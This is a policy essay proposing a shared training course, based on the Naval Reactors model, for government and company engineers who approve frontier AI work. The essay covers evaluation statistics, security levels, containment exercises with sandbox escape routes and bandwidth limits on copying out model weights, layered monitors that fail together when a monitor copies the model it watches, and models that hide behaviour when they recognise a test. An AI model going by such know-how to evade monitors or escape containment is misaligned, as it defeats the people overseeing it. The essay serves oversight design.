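A joint project may never happen. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts how likely a government-led project was to be the first to build a very advanced kind of AI, assuming that someone in the United States built it by 2035. The average answer was 34 per cent. A government-led consortium accounted for 14 points of this, a single private contractor for 9 and a government laboratory for 4. The sample was small, and the average 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent. But the respondents evidently thought that if the government did take the lead, it would probably work through companies.

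### Naval Reactors as a model, and licences for engineers

In the War on the Rocks article *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, naval officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez cite Naval Reactors directly. They want the Navy to create an AI organisation with authority over its own training and personnel. They think accountable military staff, not the companies that build AI weapons, should oversee the weapons. Sailors would learn the basic theory of AI before training on a particular system, and would learn not to trust algorithms blindly. Because these sailors would operate AI at sea, the plan resembles Nuclear Power School more than the Bettis school.

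Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes licensing the people who build AI. Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* compares her proposal to the ethical standards that bind doctors, lawyers and accountants. As Lawfare describes it, such a profession would include study at accredited universities, compulsory licences, codes of practice, and penalties up to loss of the licence. Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* quotes a passage from the proposal in which engineers would work together on technical standards and police themselves. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, the customer decides who is fit to approve the work.

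*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could centralise AI development more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. The proposed project would have a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. Project staff would have to present a safety case at each checkpoint before continuing. The board would need people who can judge safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats the shortage of that capacity at both companies and regulators as an unsolved problem.

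No published proposal appears to explain how to train those people together, so the course design below is original. It adapts naval practice to a joint project in which the government can refuse a contractor's request. Nobody has tried the design, and its numbers are illustrative.

### Who would attend

Government engineers who approve or refuse requests would take the course in the same classes as company employees who authorise training runs, dangerous tests and releases. Oak Ridge is a precedent for this. According to Yang in *Rickover's Lessons*, Westinghouse, General Electric, utilities, shipyards and Naval Reactors all sent students there. Westinghouse and General Electric were commercial rivals, as the AI laboratories are.

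In a mixed class, a government engineer can find out which of a laboratory's usual claims its own staff doubt. A company engineer learns why a reviewer might refuse a request, and can fix the problem before submitting the request. But classmates may become reluctant to refuse each other's requests. A project could reduce this risk by initially assigning government graduates to companies whose employees were not in their class.

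Most programmers and researchers would not need the course, because writing training software involves different decisions from authorising a test in which a model attacks computers. Sharma's licence would cover far more people.

Chief executives are a harder case because they make the final decision at OpenAI and, jointly with one other officer, at Anthropic. They are unlikely to spend five months in a classroom but could attend a short seminar like the one on the Challenger accident at Knolls. The project's rules would also have to stop them from overruling a qualified employee who had refused to sign.

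Rickover preferred to train beginners, but an AI project could not wait for new graduates to gain experience. Its first classes would have to be mostly people already doing the work. They would bring useful knowledge of past mistakes, along with their employers' habits.

### What they would study

The Bettis course lasted five months in 2024, or about 21 weeks. The table divides the same length of time among five subjects and a closing project.

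| Subject | Weeks | What a graduate should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of evaluation | 4 | Work out how much a set of tests can prove |
| Security | 3 | Judge whether a laboratory can protect its models from a given attacker |
| Containment | 4 | Find a route out of a test environment before a model does |
| Incident reporting | 2 | Recognise an incident and tell the right people in time |
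| Safety cases | 3 | Separate a claim from the evidence for it |
| Closing project | 5 | Write a safety case and attack someone else's |

Much of the statistics course would cover rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, it would do so about 100 times in a million tasks after release. By the same calculation as for the faulty valves, a laboratory would need to run roughly 30,000 independent tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

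Tests are often less independent than they look. A laboratory might produce 1,000 tests by writing 50 scenarios and varying each one 20 times. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 tests are worth about 95 independent ones. A student who has done this calculation would ask how many scenarios the laboratory wrote, as well as how many tests it ran.

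On security, the class could start with the five levels of protection defined by the research organisation RAND. According to Belfield, a company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but only the higher levels protect against capable states. He wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level. Students would learn to ask which attackers a security plan is meant to stop.

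Students could do exact calculations about containment. In Plan A, the data centres have so little outgoing bandwidth that a model would need decades to copy its weights out. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying them takes about 51 years at 10,000 bits a second, but less than three weeks at 10 million. A good student would add that an attack on another organisation's computers may need only a few kilobytes, so a connection slow enough to protect the weights would not prevent a repeat of the break-ins of 2026.

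In the practical part of the course, lecturers would build sandboxes with hidden faults, and students would have to find the faults before the lecturers started a test program inside. One fault might be an ordinary software update service that can also reach the internet.

Incident reporting needs fixed rules more than theory. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The company frameworks she compared called for testing after a twofold increase at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of testing respectively. The companies may since have changed their rules, but with differences this large, a joint project would have to choose one interval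 and teach it.

She also recommends an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that US agencies use for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Students could practise with a staged incident in which they have an hour to decide whether to stop a test and whom to call.

### The closing project

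Bettis students designed a reactor to meet a specification, and students in the AI course would similarly work in teams of four to write a safety case for a fictional model. Each team would include a government engineer and people from at least two companies. The lecturers would supply the model's test results, a plan of its data centre and a description of its intended use, such as writing software inside a laboratory with little supervision.

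The case would have to remain valid even if the best safeguard failed completely, a requirement borrowed from the stuck-rod rule. The table compares two designs, assuming that safeguards fail independently and that the model attempts a million harmful actions.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Network filter misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
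| Human reviewer misses | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Actions that get past all three | 1 | 1 |
| Actions that get through if the best safeguard fails | 1,000 | 100 |

The two designs look equally safe when everything works, but design A depends heavily on its monitor. A team that chose design A would have to improve the other safeguards or limit what the model could do.

The teams would then exchange cases and spend two weeks looking for flaws in them. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests what they might look for. A safety case might rely on the failure of a red team, a group of people who try to break the safeguards. The institute wants such a case to specify the limits on the red team, including whether its members could keep refining their attack. This matters because twenty failures by people who could learn from each attempt are stronger evidence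 than two hundred by people who could try only once.

An attacking team should also question the assumption of independence. If the monitor in design A is a copy of the model it watches, both may misjudge the same action, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 would no longer apply to the actions that matter most.

Examiners would mark both the case and the attack. To mark the attack, they could hide known faults in the test results and count how many each team found. Some of the faults should come from people who had never taught on the course, so that students could not pass by learning what its lecturers usually look for.

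### From certificate to authority to sign

As at Naval Reactors, graduates would work under supervision before they could approve anything. They would first be allowed to approve tests inside a sandbox, then training runs, and finally public releases. Examinations would be oral or based on observed work wherever possible, because the sailors at Charleston cheated on a written one.

Suppose a laboratory wants to give its agents access to the internet during a test. A qualified employee writes and signs the safety case. A qualified government engineer then approves the request, with or without conditions, or refuses it. If either objects, the test does not start. The laboratory can appeal to the project's board, but has to wait for an answer.

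People who have no authority to sign also need a way to object to a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent procedure that must end in a resolution, with a stand-in speaking for the employee, who can stay anonymous. This procedure would suit a joint project well, since an engineer who publicly opposed a release might later want a job with the company concerned.

The government signature would need a basis in law, because a company under commercial pressure could ignore a refusal that had no legal force. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to empower the board she proposes. Authority should also lapse unless the holder renews it, and a licence of the kind Sharma proposes could be revoked for serious misconduct.

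### How many people the course would have to train

Suppose the project has 1,000 posts whose holders should take the course, and that 15 per cent of trained people leave each year. Let N be the number of trained people in post and C the number who graduate each year. N then grows at a rate of C − 0.15N. If nobody has the training at the start, the number after t years is:

N = (C/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15t))

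Growth stops when departures equal arrivals, at N = C/0.15.

| Graduates a year | Trained after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | When all 1,000 posts are filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 242 | 352 | Never; the number levels off at 667 |
| 150 | 139 | 362 | 528 | Never quite, though it approaches 1,000 |
| 200 | 186 | 483 | 704 | After about 9.2 years |
| 400 | 371 | 966 | 1,000 | After about 3.1 years |

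Yang says the Oak Ridge school produced about 100 graduates a year. Oak Ridge's own total of nearly 1,000 graduates in fifteen years averages fewer than 70 a year, so 100 was probably the figure for a good year. A school of that size could never keep the 1,000 posts filled at this rate of turnover.

Training 400 people a year would put a heavy strain on the project. With a five-month course, an average of about 167 people would be in class (400 × 5/12), equal to a sixth of the posts. Two intakes a year would mean 200 students at once, or five classes of 40. If each class had 25 hours of teaching a week, as at Bettis in 1978, and each lecturer taught five hours a week, the school would need about 25 lecturers. Most would be experts whom the laboratories would rather keep at work. Once the posts were full, 150 graduates a year would be enough to replace those who left.

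A project could reduce the burden by first training the people who have authority to sign. If 200 of the 1,000 posts carried that authority, a school with 100 graduates a year could fill them in about 2.4 years. Everyone else could take a course of a few weeks.

The loss rate also depends on whether moves between laboratories in the project count as departures. An engineer who makes such a move can still use the common training, whereas a course on one company's own rules would lose much of its value. If two thirds of departures were moves of this kind, the project would lose only 5 per cent of its trained people a year. With 100 graduates a year, it could then fill all 1,000 posts, though this would still take about fourteen years.

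### Teaching without a settled theory

Reactor physicists can define, calculate and measure k, but AI engineers have no comparable number for how close a model is to causing serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* concedes that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a framework that OpenAI had put to policymakers. It found that most of what the framework needed to work, including measurement methods and definitions of thresholds, did not exist yet. A critic could reasonably ask what a government course would teach.

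The early naval engineers also had to teach a subject they were still working out, and they relied on critical experiments with mock-up cores when their calculations were too uncertain. Engineers can learn to work safely with a weak theory if they know how weak it is and take measurements where they cannot rely on calculation.

Unlike the physicists' mock-up, however, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and hide how it would otherwise behave. More tests would not solve this problem, and a course could only warn students about it.

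The objection therefore limits what the course could teach but does not rule it out. Lecturers could teach students to recognise when a claim goes further than its evidence, which is enough to justify refusing a request. They could not teach students how to establish that a very capable model is safe, because they would not know themselves. The first graduates would be better prepared to refuse requests than to approve them, which would frustrate project staff who wanted quick approvals.

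### A syllabus that ages in months

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task an AI model can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.4 during a five-month course. If the lecturers had settled the syllabus a year before the course began, task length would have grown about nineteenfold between then and graduation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) gives slower doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. Even at those rates, abilities would grow by 64 per cent and 100 per cent respectively during the course.

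Parts of the syllabus, such as the correction for related tests and the reasons for reporting an incident quickly, will be the same in ten years. Lists of dangerous abilities, methods of attack and descriptions of current safeguards could be out of date before the examination. It would make sense to teach the lasting material first and write the rest shortly before each class starts.

The certificate is a bigger problem than the course. In 1979, naval reactor operators requalified every two years, but their plants changed slowly. A four-month doubling time means a 64-fold increase over two years. Requalifying every year would still allow an eightfold increase between examinations, so people with authority to sign would probably need a few days of new material every four months as well as an annual examination.

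A shorter course would help with both pace and staffing. A ten-week course with 400 graduates a year would have about 77 people in class at any time instead of 167. But the closing project, which is the part most like the work graduates would do, takes five weeks. Keeping it would leave only five weeks for the teaching that prepares students for it, so the planners would have to cut most of that teaching or have students study it at home before they arrived.

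### Shared errors

A common course could teach every laboratory the same mistake, such as the belief that a model's written reasoning reliably reveals its intentions. Today each company writes its own rules, so a mistake at one laboratory may not be repeated at another.

A third reviewer with different training would reduce this risk. In the earlier illustration, about 53 of 1,000 errors got past two reviewers with the same training. If the third reviewer missed one in ten errors for unrelated reasons, only about five of the 53 would get through. A joint project could reserve some reviewing posts for people who had not taken the course, and make challenging its teaching part of their job.

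The course could also include lecturers who favour different approaches to AI safety. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate research team for each approach, since nobody knows which will work, and the same reasoning could apply to teaching. The course would be less tidy, and some students might leave unsure what to do, but that may be better than 400 people a year leaving with the same unjustified confidence.

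### Secrets and pay

Bettis lecturers could discuss their real designs because everyone in the room worked for the same programme. AI laboratories compete, and Noahpinion points out that much of the best information on automated AI research stays inside them. An OpenAI employee would not want to explain the company's newest safeguards to a class that included people from Anthropic and Google.

Much of the teaching could do without such secrets. The closing project uses a fictional model, and containment exercises could use older models or ones that anyone can download. Companies could report past failures to government lecturers, who would remove the names and commercial details before turning them into lessons. Students would still have to learn the latest methods at their own laboratory. The government engineers would have to learn them there too, after signing a secrecy agreement.

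Pay is harder to deal with. Lecturers could stay on their companies' payrolls, as the part-time teachers at Bettis presumably did. But laboratories would want to hire government engineers who had just learned to judge safety cases, probably at much higher salaries. If trained government staff left at 30 per cent a year instead of 15, a school of a given size could sustain only half as many of them.

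The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre as one remedy. Such centres can recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. McLemore and Jimenez point to the special pay that helps keep nuclear operators in the Navy, and add that interesting problems also attract people. A project could also bar former approvers, for a year or two, from joining a laboratory they had supervised, though this might put off some good candidates.

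### Work done by AI agents

In the same June 2026 publication, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. If AI agents write most of the software, and perhaps soon most of the safety cases, training humans may look like an expensive way to influence a shrinking share of the work.

As long as a person has to sign off before code is used, that person's judgment matters, whoever wrote it. It may matter more when agents do the work, because fewer employees will have examined the code closely.

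The number of requests is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a government engineer receives ten requests a week and spends four hours on each. If agents help the laboratory send thirty, the engineer can spend only 80 minutes on each, or study ten properly and approve the rest unread. If the engineer picks the ten at random, at least two thirds of the faulty requests will be missed on average. The project could hire three times as many approvers, but the staffing table suggests that this would take a long time.

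AI could also review AI. In Plan A, models from other companies and countries watch each model's actions and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. Using a different company's model should reduce shared errors, though models trained on similar data may still miss the same problems. Graduates would then need to know how to test an AI reviewer. They could plant faults and count how many it missed, as they did in their closing project.

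The Institute for Progress recommends that the government develop a strategy for managing the risks of automated AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse would have her board set firm limits on the authority of AI systems and increase oversight as those systems speed up research. These limits would give human approvers time to do their work. Without them, even graduates of a well-designed course could end up approving whatever the agents submit.

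### Cheaper ways to set a common standard

RAND describes four ways to hold AI companies to common security standards. The government could enforce rules on high-risk developers or authorise companies to supply AI to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves while sharing intelligence and expertise with the government. A joint project could adopt any of these approaches without a five-month course.

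Written rules are the cheapest option. A single page could require every laboratory to allow ten attempts at each test task and to report a breach within a day, which would immediately remove some of the differences between companies. OpenAI proposes building national rules on the consensus that state laws already reflect. But rules work poorly in cases their writers did not foresee. For example, a rule can require a safety case, but it cannot ensure that its reader notices that the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors.

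Laboratories that run the same test software in the same way should get comparable results. The Institute for Progress wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would develop technology for verifying what AI developers do. Shared tools also save each company the trouble of building its own. But a company can train a model, even unintentionally, to do well on a known test, and someone still has to judge whether the test suits the danger being assessed.

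Outside audits provide that judgment without sending company staff to school. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which gives companies a reason to join that the White House accord lacks. However, the private bodies might be lenient to attract developers, and the government would need its own experts to notice. The Institute for Security and Technology says nobody has yet built the organisations that would assess AI companies, so their staff would need training as well.

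By comparison, the full course would cost roughly $83 million a year, not counting lecturers or buildings, if it kept 167 people in class and each student's time cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the entire Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government could probably test many more models if it spent the course's money on testing instead.

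The options could also be combined in stages. A joint project could first issue written rules and common tools, then train the government approvers and outside auditors who have to apply them. If there were 60 such people, with the same 15 per cent turnover, a single class of 40 a year would fill the posts in about 1.7 years. The students' time would cost roughly $8 million a year. The project could plant faults in realistic safety cases and test whether graduates found more of them than auditors who had only the rules and tools. It could then decide whether to send several hundred company employees to the course as well.
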